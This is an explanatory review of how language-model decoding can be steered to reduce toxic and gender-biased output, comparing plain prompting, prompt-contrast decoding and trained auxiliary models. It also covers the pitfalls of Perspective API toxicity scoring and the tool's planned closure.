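# Reducing toxicity and gender bias in generated text by comparing prompts during decoding, and how this compares with steering by trained auxiliary models

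## How a language model chooses the next word, and where a control can act

Controlled text generation changes what a language model writes as it writes, without retraining it. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each small piece of text that could come next, and it writes by repeating this prediction one piece at a time. Models learn to predict from huge crawls of the web, so they also pick up its insults, threats and stereotypes. One way to reduce these is to put an instruction in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue. Another is to change the probabilities before each word is chosen. To guide that change, researchers have mainly tried using either the same model with a second, deliberately harmful prompt or a second model trained to tell harmful text from harmless text.

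All of these act somewhere in the same short process, which turns text into scores, scores into probabilities, and probabilities into a word.

### From text to probabilities

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually around ten thousand to a hundred thousand, according to Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. At each step, the network condenses the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get that token's *logit*, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative.

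Probabilities have to be positive and add up to one. A function called the softmax takes care of both, by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example for the text "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary of only four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.5. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. This set of probabilities is the *next-word distribution*.

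Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged, because a logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that all the tokens share. Adding to a single logit therefore multiplies that token's weight. Lowering the logit of "all" by 0.7 roughly halves its weight, so its probability drops from .44 to .28, and the probability of "the" rises from .33 to .42 even though its logit hasn't changed. Nearly every control that works on the distribution amounts to adjusting logits this way across the whole vocabulary.

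The program then picks one token, appends it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the next position. In the textbook example, once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of .77. A control can therefore act at every token, and changing one token changes the input to all later predictions.

### From probabilities to a word

Picking the token is a separate step, called decoding. There are several ways to do it, and the choice of method affects how large a control's effect looks.

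*Pure sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Its weakness is the tail, the thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but have a combined probability large enough to matter. Aboulalaâ supposes that 3% of the probability goes to implausible tokens, so a 500-token text is practically certain to contain at least one. The continuations in toxicity experiments are much shorter, but at the same 3%, a 32-token continuation would still have about a 62% chance of containing one.

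*Top-k sampling* keeps the *k* most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With *k* = 2 in the example, "all" and "the" are left with .57 and .43. The number *k* stays the same whether there is one sensible continuation or hundreds. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus (or top-p) sampling to address this. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, such as .9.

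*Temperature* reshapes the distribution without removing anything. The program divides every logit by a number *T* before the softmax, so a *T* below 1 stretches the gaps between logits and a *T* above 1 shrinks them. For the same four words, Jurafsky and Martin get:

| Next word | Logit | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .44 | .59 | .95 | .27 |
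| the | 0.9 | .33 | .32 | .05 | .26 |
| your | 0.1 | .15 | .07 | .00 | .24 |
| that | −0.5 | .08 | .02 | .00 | .23 |

As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. This limit is called *greedy decoding*, which always outputs the most probable token.

*Beam search* looks further ahead than greedy decoding. It tracks several partial texts at once (three, if the beam size is 3), extends each by one token, and keeps the three with the highest overall probability. Suppose the best word after "all" had a probability of .5 and the best word after "the" had .9. The pair starting with "all" would score .44 × .5 = .22 and the pair starting with "the" .33 × .9 = .30, so beam search would choose "the" where greedy decoding would choose "all". Beam search works well for translation, where the input largely determines the output, but in open-ended writing it tends to produce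 bland text that gets stuck in loops.

If a control lowers the logit of "all" by 0.2, its probability under pure sampling falls from .44 to .39, a small change that would show up over a few thousand draws. Under greedy decoding, the output stays the same, because the logit of "all" is now 1.0, still above the 0.9 of "the". If the control lowers the logit by 0.4 instead, greedy decoding always picks "the", while the probability of "all" under pure sampling only falls to .35. A temperature of 0.1 falls between these two methods. At that temperature, lowering the logit by 0.2 reduces the probability of "all" from .95 to .73, because dividing by the temperature magnifies both the change and the gap between the logits. The same control can therefore have no effect, a small effect or a large one, depending on the decoding method and temperature, which are set separately from the control.

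Published experiments use different decoding settings. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, generated 20-token continuations by beam search with a beam size of 3. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, generated 32-token continuations by pure sampling for their own method and most of the methods they compared it with. Their toxicity figures would not be comparable even if both groups had used the same model and prompts.

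### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A *base model* has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. It may well follow a question with another question, because questions often appear in lists. An *instruction-tuned model* has also been trained on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually then on people's preferences between responses, to make its own more helpful and harmless. Chat assistants are instruction-tuned models. The experiments by Schick and colleagues and by Pei and colleagues used the base models GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and OPT-6.7B, which has 6.7 billion.

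Besides making a model more likely to follow instructions, the extra training concentrates probability on fewer next words. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured this with a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. A model that chose evenly among twelve tokens would score 12. Tuned models scored two to five times lower than their base versions overall, and at the start of an output, tuning could reduce the score from 12 to 1.2. In both kinds of model, the score also tended to fall as the output grew longer.

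Decoding settings should matter less when a model has fewer plausible next words to choose from, and to some extent they do. On science and mathematics exam questions, moving from cautious sampling (temperature 0.6, nucleus threshold 0.9) to pure sampling cut the accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of its tuned version only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Yang and colleagues report a change of under 10% for tuned models, which somewhat understates their own results. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, a relative loss of a fifth, compared with almost a third for its base version.

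The same control has less effect on a sharper distribution. Lowering a word's logit by 0.5 reduces its probability from .99 to .98, but from .44 to about .33. This is arithmetic and not a finding about toxicity, and a tuned model may have much less toxicity to remove. Still, a control strength that works on GPT2-XL may have no visible effect on a chat assistant.

### Perplexity

A control that made a model write gibberish would reduce toxicity very effectively, so experimenters also need some check on the quality of the text. The usual one is *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is according to some reference model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

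$$\text{perplexity} = P(\text{text})^{-1/n}$$

and lower values count as more fluent. With the textbook's figures, the two tokens "all the" have a joint probability of .44 × .77 = .34, and so a perplexity of $1/\sqrt{.34}$, or about 1.7. Jurafsky and Martin caution against comparing perplexities from models that cut text into tokens differently.

Papers also use "perplexity" for different measurements. Pei and colleagues assessed the generated text by having GPT-3, a much larger model, score each method's continuations. Schick and colleagues assessed how much the control damaged the model's predictions on ordinary prose, by measuring how well the model still predicted a fixed collection of Wikipedia text with the control switched on.

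Perplexity also depends on the sampling method. In experiments by Pei and colleagues, a rival method called FUDGE got a perplexity of 22.1 on randomly chosen prompts, against 49.9 for the model with no control. They attribute the low figure to top-k sampling, since FUDGE ran with *k* = 100 and everything else ran with pure sampling. Top-k sampling lowers perplexity by excluding the least likely tokens.

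### Two tasks and three kinds of control

In the toxicity task, the model continues the opening of a text, often one that is already abusive, and a classifier estimates how toxic readers would find the continuation. In the gender task, the model receives a sentence about someone in a given occupation that stops just before a pronoun, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of "she", "her" and "hers" with those of "he", "him" and "his". OPT-6.7B gives the female pronouns a probability of .81 when the person is a nurse and .11 when the person is a carpenter. The gender test requires no sampling, so its results don't depend on sampling settings such as temperature and top-k, which makes them easier to interpret than the toxicity results.

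There are three kinds of control to compare.

*Plain prompting* puts an instruction before the text, such as a statement that what follows is not toxic, and then samples as usual. It needs only text access, meaning the ability to send the model words and get words back.

*Prompt-contrast decoding* runs one model under two or more prompts, typically the ordinary prompt and one that invites the harm, and shifts the next-word distribution away from words that the harmful prompt makes more likely. It needs the logits or log-probabilities at every step but no training data, because a sentence of plain English describes the harm.

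*Auxiliary models* are separate models, trained on labelled examples of the harm, that raise or lower the probability of each candidate token as the main model generates text. Using them requires both training data and access to the main model's logits.

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, draw a finer distinction between auxiliary models that are classifiers and those that are small language models. Both kinds must be trained beforehand, which is what matters most when judging the effort of setting up a method. The amount of training data varies enormously. Pei and colleagues trained FUDGE's toxicity classifier on the labels of a dataset with over 100,000 prompts, excluding the test prompts, but had 792 examples for gender. A classifier also has to judge each candidate token separately, which is impractical for a whole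 vocabulary, so FUDGE uses top-k sampling.

One version of PREADD, the prompt-contrast method of Pei and colleagues, relies on labeled data even though it trains nothing. It picks its harmful prompt from a bank of the 1,000 most toxic sentences in the same dataset (again without the test prompts), and someone had to label those sentences.

With access to the logits, a user can adjust the next-word distribution directly and set the control strength, a number that can be raised until the toxicity falls or the text becomes incoherent. An instruction in the prompt has no such setting, so if it fails there is no obvious way to apply it more strongly.

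Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read its logits, but companies that offer a model over the internet decide what to return. Pei and colleagues noted in 2023 that PREADD would run only inefficiently through OpenAI's GPT-3 service. Access has since become less consistent. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that several GPT-5 models returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though GPT-5.1 still returned some values. According to a post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models had not supported logprobs since the first one, o1-preview. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, states only that parameter support can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Of the three controls, only plain prompting is available to an outsider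 using a model that returns no probabilities.

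## How toxicity is scored

Most toxicity experiments on these methods take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and score the generated text with Perspective API, a free automatic scorer run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Researchers condense the scores into one or two summary figures, and the choice of figure can decide which of two methods looks better. Perspective API has changed over the years without notice, and it will close at the end of 2026.

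### The prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts* from sentences in a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Only about 2% of the documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, so a random sample would have contained little toxic text. Instead, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scoring range, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half, kept the first half as the prompt, and scored the halves separately. By those scores, 21,744 prompts were toxic and 77,272 were not.

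The prompts average about twelve tokens. When GPT-2 generated 25 continuations of each prompt, at least one was toxic for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones.

Many later papers use only the "challenging" subset, the 1,225 prompts for which all five of the uncontrolled models that Gehman and colleagues tested wrote at least one continuation scoring 0.9. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. Others look innocent but contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". Schick and colleagues tested their method on this subset, and *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) used a version with 1,199 prompts. Because the prompts were selected this way, toxicity rates on them are far higher than an ordinary user would see, which leaves plenty of room for a control to show an effect.

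### What Perspective returns

Perspective gives a short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes, such as threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity, but most studies use only the toxicity score. Jigsaw trained the original model on human-labelled comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that the labelling instructions were looser than the definition. Labellers could count a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it was likely to drive people away, while the definition requires both.

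The score measures how confident the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that a text scoring 0.7 isn't necessarily worse than one scoring 0.5. A plainly rude remark can therefore score higher than a veiled threat.

Researchers disagree about whether the score is a true probability. Gehman and colleagues treat it as one because Jigsaw calibrated the model's outputs. Hartmann and colleagues call it uncalibrated because Jigsaw used a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real collection. This matters a great deal when toxicity is rare. On the half-toxic dataset, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 2% of a model's continuations are toxic and the classifier otherwise behaves the same way, the odds fall to 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18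 to 1, a probability of roughly 16%. As a control method makes toxic text rarer, false alarms therefore make up a larger share of the remaining high scores.

### Four summary statistics

Sampling is random, so experimenters usually draw several continuations per prompt. They summarise the scores in four main ways:

- The *mean score* averages over all continuations.
- The *toxic fraction* is the share of all continuations that score above 0.5.
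- The *expected maximum toxicity* takes the highest score for each prompt and averages these maximums over the prompts.
- The *toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5.

Here are invented scores for two methods, with four prompts and three continuations each:

| Prompt | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 |
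| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

The four statistics come out as follows:

| Statistic | Method A | Method B | Less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 4.2 / 12 = 0.35 | 3.0 / 12 = 0.25 | B |
| Toxic fraction | 3 / 12 = 25% | 2 / 12 = 17% | B |
| Expected maximum toxicity | (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.40 | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.50 | A |
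| Toxicity probability | 1 / 4 = 25% | 2 / 4 = 50% | A |

Method A generates more toxic text than Method B but scores better on statistics based on each prompt's worst continuation, because all of its toxic text follows a single prompt, while Method B's is spread over two.

The same thing happens in real results. Saglam and Kalogerias compared their method, TIDE, with RAD, which steers the model using a trained scoring model. On GPT-2 Large, with three continuations per prompt, RAD at its strongest setting had the lower mean score (0.102 against 0.122) and the lower expected maximum toxicity (0.134 against 0.156). Yet 4.6% of prompts led to a toxic continuation under RAD, compared with 0.3% under TIDE. TIDE queries Perspective during generation and stops adjusting a prompt once the score drops below 0.5, so its continuations almost always score below the threshold, but it doesn't push the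 scores much lower.

The statistics based on the worst continuation also depend on how many continuations are drawn per prompt. If each continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, independently of the others, a prompt has a 14% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in three and a 72% chance in 25. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt for most methods but only 10 for PPLM, a slow method that uses a toxicity classifier to alter the model's internal state. They listed the results side by side, which makes PPLM look better relative to the other methods than it should. This problem doesn't arise with a single continuation per prompt, as in the beam-search experiments by Schick and colleagues, because the expected maximum then equals the mean and the toxicity probability equals the fraction of continuations that are toxic.

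A benchmark may calculate a familiar statistic in an unusual way. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) examines HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models. HELM generates five continuations per prompt, with settings that tend to make all five identical. It counts identical toxic texts once but still divides by five, so a model that writes the same toxic sentence five times gets a toxic fraction of 20% for that prompt.

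### Which text the scorer sees

Researchers usually score the continuation without its prompt. Scoring the two together would mix the model's behaviour with text the experimenter supplied. If the prompt is an insult that scores 0.9 by itself, the combined text will probably score high whatever the model adds, so even a control method that works perfectly will seem to do little.

Scoring the continuation alone has the opposite weakness. A continuation such as "and they had it coming" looks mild until one reads the threat it endorses. Perspective scores each text in isolation, so its score can't reflect that context. When Welbl and colleagues collected human ratings, they showed people both the prompt and the continuation and asked whether the continuation *added* to the prompt's toxicity. Added toxicity is closer to what a control should prevent, but the automatic score doesn't measure it.

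Continuations in these experiments are also very short. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can be too few for a reader to judge, and that a hard cut-off can split a harmless word and leave a fragment that looks like a vulgar one. Perspective's scores tended to agree better with human ratings when continuations were longer. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective processes only the first 501 characters, an undocumented limit, but continuations of 20 or 32 tokens normally fit well within it.

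### How well the scores match human judgment

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgment on two small samples. On 100 continuations by GPT-2, their ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with Perspective's scores (1 would be a perfect match), and they agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a text was toxic. On 100 web documents written by people, the figures were 0.83 and 88%. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% in support of their 0.5 threshold, but the 80% is the relevant figure because these experiments use Perspective to score generated text.

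People also disagree with each other, so no scorer could match them all. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each text, and measured an agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. The crowdworkers hired by Schick and colleagues agreed on toxicity 78% of the time. They rated 39% of the continuations by uncontrolled GPT2-XL as toxic, while Perspective flagged 69%.

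Although Perspective is too strict, Welbl and colleagues found that it broadly ranks methods correctly, since methods with lower average Perspective scores also tended to get lower average ratings from people. But after strong detoxification, most continuations that scored above 0.75 were false alarms, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Perspective is also oversensitive to words for minority groups. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Perspective scores are therefore reasonable evidence of a large drop in toxicity from a high starting point, but poor evidence of a small difference between two methods that both score near zero.

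Later checks of Perspective have given mixed results, partly because researchers used different thresholds. For *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), three of its authors labelled text that models had written about images. With a threshold of 0.3, Perspective agreed with them as well as they agreed with each other on one set of texts (0.88, on another scale where 1 is complete agreement). On a second set, adding Perspective as a fourth rater lowered the agreement from 0.86 to 0.72. In *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (2024), Perspective with a threshold of 0.55 matched human coders more closely than any of the language models tested. But Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of congressional tweets in which no threshold detected incivility well. The best F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one figure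 with a maximum of 1, was 0.33. A threshold that works for one kind of text and one definition of harm may not work for others.

### Silent retraining

Researchers could use Perspective only by sending text to Jigsaw's service, which returned scores from whichever version was running that day. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, did not announce every update, and gave users no way to use an earlier version.

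Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in February 2023 by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts texts with the service. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper reports 49%. The average prompt score had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the top quarter of the score range, only about 5,200 remained there.

Many of the score changes look like corrections. A sentence introducing an Indonesian football club whose name contains an English sexual term fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Several ordinary sentences about internet-connected devices fell from nearly 0.8 to about 0.02. In the other direction, 232 prompts were newly classed as toxic, and the largest increases were for prompts with vulgar words in unusual spellings or compounds that the old version had missed.

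Improving the scorer, though, distorts comparisons between papers as much as making it worse would. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations a few months after publication, the figure was 23.6%. A new method that produced exactly the same text as UDDIA would appear to cut toxicity by 29% if its developers compared their new scores with the published figure.

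No simple correction can fix this, because the scores didn't change equally for every method. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic than before, and DAPT, which trains a model further on harmless text, looked less toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the 37 models in HELM after it had been running for only about six months. The toxic fraction had changed for 13 of them, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

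Many papers also score their continuations with a newer version of the scorer but keep the 2020 division into toxic and non-toxic prompts. The toxic group then includes about 10,000 prompts that the 2023 version rated non-toxic, so models seem less toxic than they would if the same version had scored both prompts and continuations. The challenging subset also depends on the 2020 version.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore every text in a comparison, record the scoring date, and avoid comparisons with older results whose text is unavailable. Saglam and Kalogerias did this, rerunning and rescoring every rival method. Schick and colleagues' 2021 figures and Pei and colleagues' 2023 figures come from different periods of the scoring service, which is another reason, besides their decoding settings, not to compare them directly.

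### The closure of Perspective and its replacements

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and a change in its priorities.

The closure affects a large body of research. In a survey first posted in April 2026, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter the models' training data, and 50 to study online discussion. Another 83 compared other systems with it, and 18 were critiques. After the closure, nobody will be able to use Perspective to check published scores or score new text. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to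 see how a new scorer differs from Perspective on old text, but not to learn how Perspective would have scored the output of a new control method. To compare a new method with an old one, they will have to score text from both with a different scorer.

Researchers already use several, and they differ in who defines toxicity and in whether the scorer can change unannounced:

| Scorer | What it returns | Who sets the definition | Can it change unannounced? |
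|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | A score from 0 to 1 | Jigsaw, through the training data | No, if researchers keep the same copy |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Results in 13 fixed categories | OpenAI | Yes |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | A judgment against a written policy | Whoever writes the policy | Not the model, but the policy may differ between papers |
| A general language model as judge | A rating on any scale | Whoever writes the prompt | Yes, if a company hosts it |

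Detoxify, a freely available classifier, is the closest substitute for Perspective. Its developers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it inherits much of Perspective's notion of toxicity. They warn in its documentation that it rates profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. Saglam and Kalogerias used Detoxify to check their Perspective results. This helps guard against a method that has merely learned to get good scores from one classifier, but less well than using a classifier with independent training data would.

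Guard models such as Llama Guard check whether text violates a safety policy, rather than whether it is rude. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test of Llama Guard on 210 responses that Perspective had scored above 0.9 on at least one attribute. Llama Guard classified 49 as unsafe under its default policy and 68 under a policy modelled on Perspective's definitions. The researchers read the responses and thought Llama Guard's verdicts were questionable. Swapping one scorer for the other would change a model's reported toxicity by a large factor.

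Unlike Perspective, general language models can rate severity directly. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts on X, used them instead of Perspective for this reason. Ratings from two small models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemma 3 4B, correlated with human ratings at 0.77 and 0.72. Both correlations are higher than the 0.65 from 2020, but the texts and raters were different.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared toxicity scores from Perspective, Detoxify and ten recent language models with human ratings of 521 sentences. Fifteen people rated each sentence from 1 to 7. On average, Perspective's scores were 0.82 points too low and Detoxify's were 1.03 points too low, while the language models were off by only 0.16. The test is somewhat unfair to the older classifiers, because it treats their confidence that a sentence is toxic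 as a rating of how toxic it is. People might give a mildly rude sentence a 3, while a classifier that is rightly confident the sentence isn't toxic gives it a score near zero.

The language models' average toxicity rating also shifted by as much as 0.93 points when only the rating scale changed, and by up to 0.53 when only the model changed. A scale from −3 to 3 produced ratings that were too high, probably because the models treated zero as "neutral". Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the error by about a third. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that anyone using a language model as a judge publish its settings and prompt, and that new projects choose models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers so that others can repeat the scoring.

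## Telling the model not to be toxic or biased

The simplest control is to ask the model not to be toxic or biased, so a more elaborate method ought to at least do better than that. Asking works far better with some models than with others, and the better it works, the harder it is to beat.

### Why a request might backfire

Schick and colleagues built a decoding method instead of putting a line such as "The following text does not contain a threat" in front of the prompt. They gave two reasons to expect such a line to fail.

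One problem is negation. Most harms have no word for their absence, so the request usually needs a "not", and language models of the time often handled "not" badly. A model that ignores the word treats an instruction not to write threats as a sign that a threat follows.

The other reason, which they thought more important, is that a disclaimer implies the text touches on a sensitive subject. When people introduce a text as "not racist", it is usually because somebody might think it is. A reader therefore expects something connected with race, and would be surprised to read that the sun is shining. A base model learns from text in which people use disclaimers this way, so the disclaimer should shift it towards sensitive subjects even if it handles "not" perfectly.

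Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 1% of all texts touch on race and a fifth of those are racist, so 0.2% of all texts are racist. Suppose also that writers put the disclaimer on 1 in 100 texts that touch on race, but on only 1 in 100,000 of the others. Then about 91% of the texts with a disclaimer touch on race. Even if the disclaimer halves the chance that such a text is racist, from 20% to 10%, about 9% of the texts with a disclaimer are racist, which is about 45 times the overall rate.

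A positive wording should work if negation is the problem, but it may fail if the implication is, because people seldom announce that a text is polite unless there is some doubt about it. Schick and colleagues tested neither prediction, and their experiments include no plain-prompting baseline.

### A polite prompt makes GPT-2 ruder

Wang and Demberg (2024), in *RSA-Control*, tried a positive wording as a baseline for their own prompt-contrast method. They put the line "The following sentences contain polite, respectful, peaceful and clean language:" before each of 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and generated 20 tokens by beam search. The share of continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 went up at all four sizes of GPT-2:

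| Model | No added prompt | Polite prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 47.4% | 53.1% | +5.7 |
| GPT2-medium | 51.4% | 57.5% | +6.1 |
| GPT2-large | 51.9% | 58.4% | +6.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 52.7% | 60.6% | +7.9 |

For GPT2-large, this amounts to about 78 more toxic continuations. Profanity rose from 41.4% to 48.7%, while threats stayed at 5.8%.

The polite prompt contains no "not" and no word for anything harmful, so poor handling of negation can't explain the result. Negation might still make things worse, but Wang and Demberg did not test a negated prompt alongside the positive one. They favour the other explanation, that text labelled as harmless in the training data could often be read as toxic by somebody.

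That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The experiment didn't include a neutral opening for comparison, such as "The following sentences come from a website:", and perhaps any introductory line would have had the same effect. The explanation also fits many of the challenging prompts less well, because they are already abusive and don't need a disclaimer to bring up a touchy subject. A promise of politeness followed by an obscenity might instead look like sarcasm, which a model trained to continue text would then continue. The size of the increase is uncertain too, because under beam search a slight shift in the probabilities can replace the whole continuation.

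### The objection that these are base models

GPT-2 is a base model, so it continues a request as if it were the opening of a document. The plain-prompting baseline in PREADD has the same limitation. A tuned model can respond very differently. In Wang and Demberg's own study, telling Llama-2-7b-chat to summarise news articles for a primary-school student raised the summaries' average score on a standard readability scale from 54 to 76, where higher means easier to read.

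Readability is not toxicity or bias, though, and tuned models don't respond equally well to every request.

### Asking tuned models to avoid gender stereotypes

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four instruction-tuned models on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In a sentence like "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was", the model has to choose whom "her" refers to. Half of the sentences are ambiguous, and in the other half only one answer makes sense. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers compared how often the model chose it for male and for female pronouns. The bias score is the average size of these differences in percentage points, and 0 is ideal. The test measures how a model interprets pronouns rather than which pronouns it would write.

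They tried eleven debiasing prompts and reported results for the most effective. The candidates included "You are an assistant that avoids gender stereotypes and answers truthfully" and a request to attend only to grammar. They ran the test both with and without three worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | No examples | No examples, debiasing prompt | Three examples | Three examples, debiasing prompt |
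|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 | 25.8 | 25.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2 | 29.7 | 27.1 | 26.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8 (doubtful) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

The first figure for Mistral is doubtful because its whole row of published results is identical to the one for Llama 3 8B, probably because of a copying error. In the other comparisons, the debiasing prompt changed the score by less than three points and sometimes made it worse. Even the gain on Llama 3 8B without examples was mixed, because bias fell from 48.7 to 42.2 on ambiguous sentences but rose from 7.3 to 9.5 on sentences with only one sensible answer.

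Occupations that leaned male or female without the debiasing prompt also still did so with it. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the occupations' scores under the prompt with their scores when the same model simply continued a sentence, and found correlations of 0.92 to 0.98.

Most of the longer procedures did no better. With four that had the model explain or reconsider its answers, Llama 3 8B scored between 28.5 and 29.6, slightly worse than its 27.8 without debiasing. The exception was a procedure that asks the question with neutral placeholders in place of the original terms, then asks again with the terms restored. It cut the score to 5.7 for Llama 3 8B, 6.0 for Llama 3 70B and 18.0 for Falcon. It also lowered accuracy on the unambiguous sentences, from 95% to 90% for Llama 3 8B and from 93% to 77% for Falcon.

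Another approach was to assert the opposite stereotype, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. This reduced Llama 3 8B's score from 27.8 to 9.3, but it reversed the usual leanings of the less biased Llama 3 70B and raised its score from 9.9 to 18.1. Unlike the GPT-2 experiment, this one included a neutral comparison. Adding irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" left Llama 3 8B's score close to its baseline, at 28.9, so the improvement came from the content of the added line.

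Just mentioning gender in a prompt can also change a model's answers. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that most of the models tested often changed their choice of pronoun when the prompt made clear that the task was about gender, although Llama-3.1-8B changed little. A lower bias score after a debiasing prompt may therefore come partly from the word "gender" rather than the request for fairness.

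In 2023, Ganguli and colleagues were already instructing models to correct themselves to get fairer answers, an approach called "moral self-correction". *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a fixed procedure based on psychological research into human prejudice. The model first answers normally and then revises its answer in three steps. In one version, it checks whether the answer relies on a stereotype, imagines a person who defies the stereotype, and fills in details about that person.

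They tested revision on five bias benchmarks, including WinoBias, using two instruction-tuned Llama models (8B and 70B parameters) and a 27B Qwen3.5 model. On the two larger models, revision without extra training had the best average rank, ahead of eleven earlier methods, some of which retrain the model or intervene during decoding. On the smallest model, it came second to a combination of revision and training. Average ranks don't show how large the differences were, and the lead over earlier methods was narrower on the 70B model. Still, this is a good result for a method that needs only text access to the model and a second round of generation.

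This result is hard to reconcile fully with Sivakumar and colleagues' finding that making Llama 3 8B reconsider its answers slightly raised its bias score. The explicit steps may be what helps, but the two studies also used different models and benchmarks.

### Asking a tuned model to avoid toxicity

There is less evidence on toxicity, partly because researchers still prefer to test detoxification on base models. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) used base models because models without safety training are more likely to produce toxic text in response to provocative prompts.

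Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that had led to toxic completions, along with the instruction "Complete the following sentence in a non-toxic, respectful, and positive manner." With this instruction, 64% of the completions scored below 0.5 on Perspective, compared with 5% without it, so generating new completions doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Average fluency fell from 1.48 to 1.32 on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

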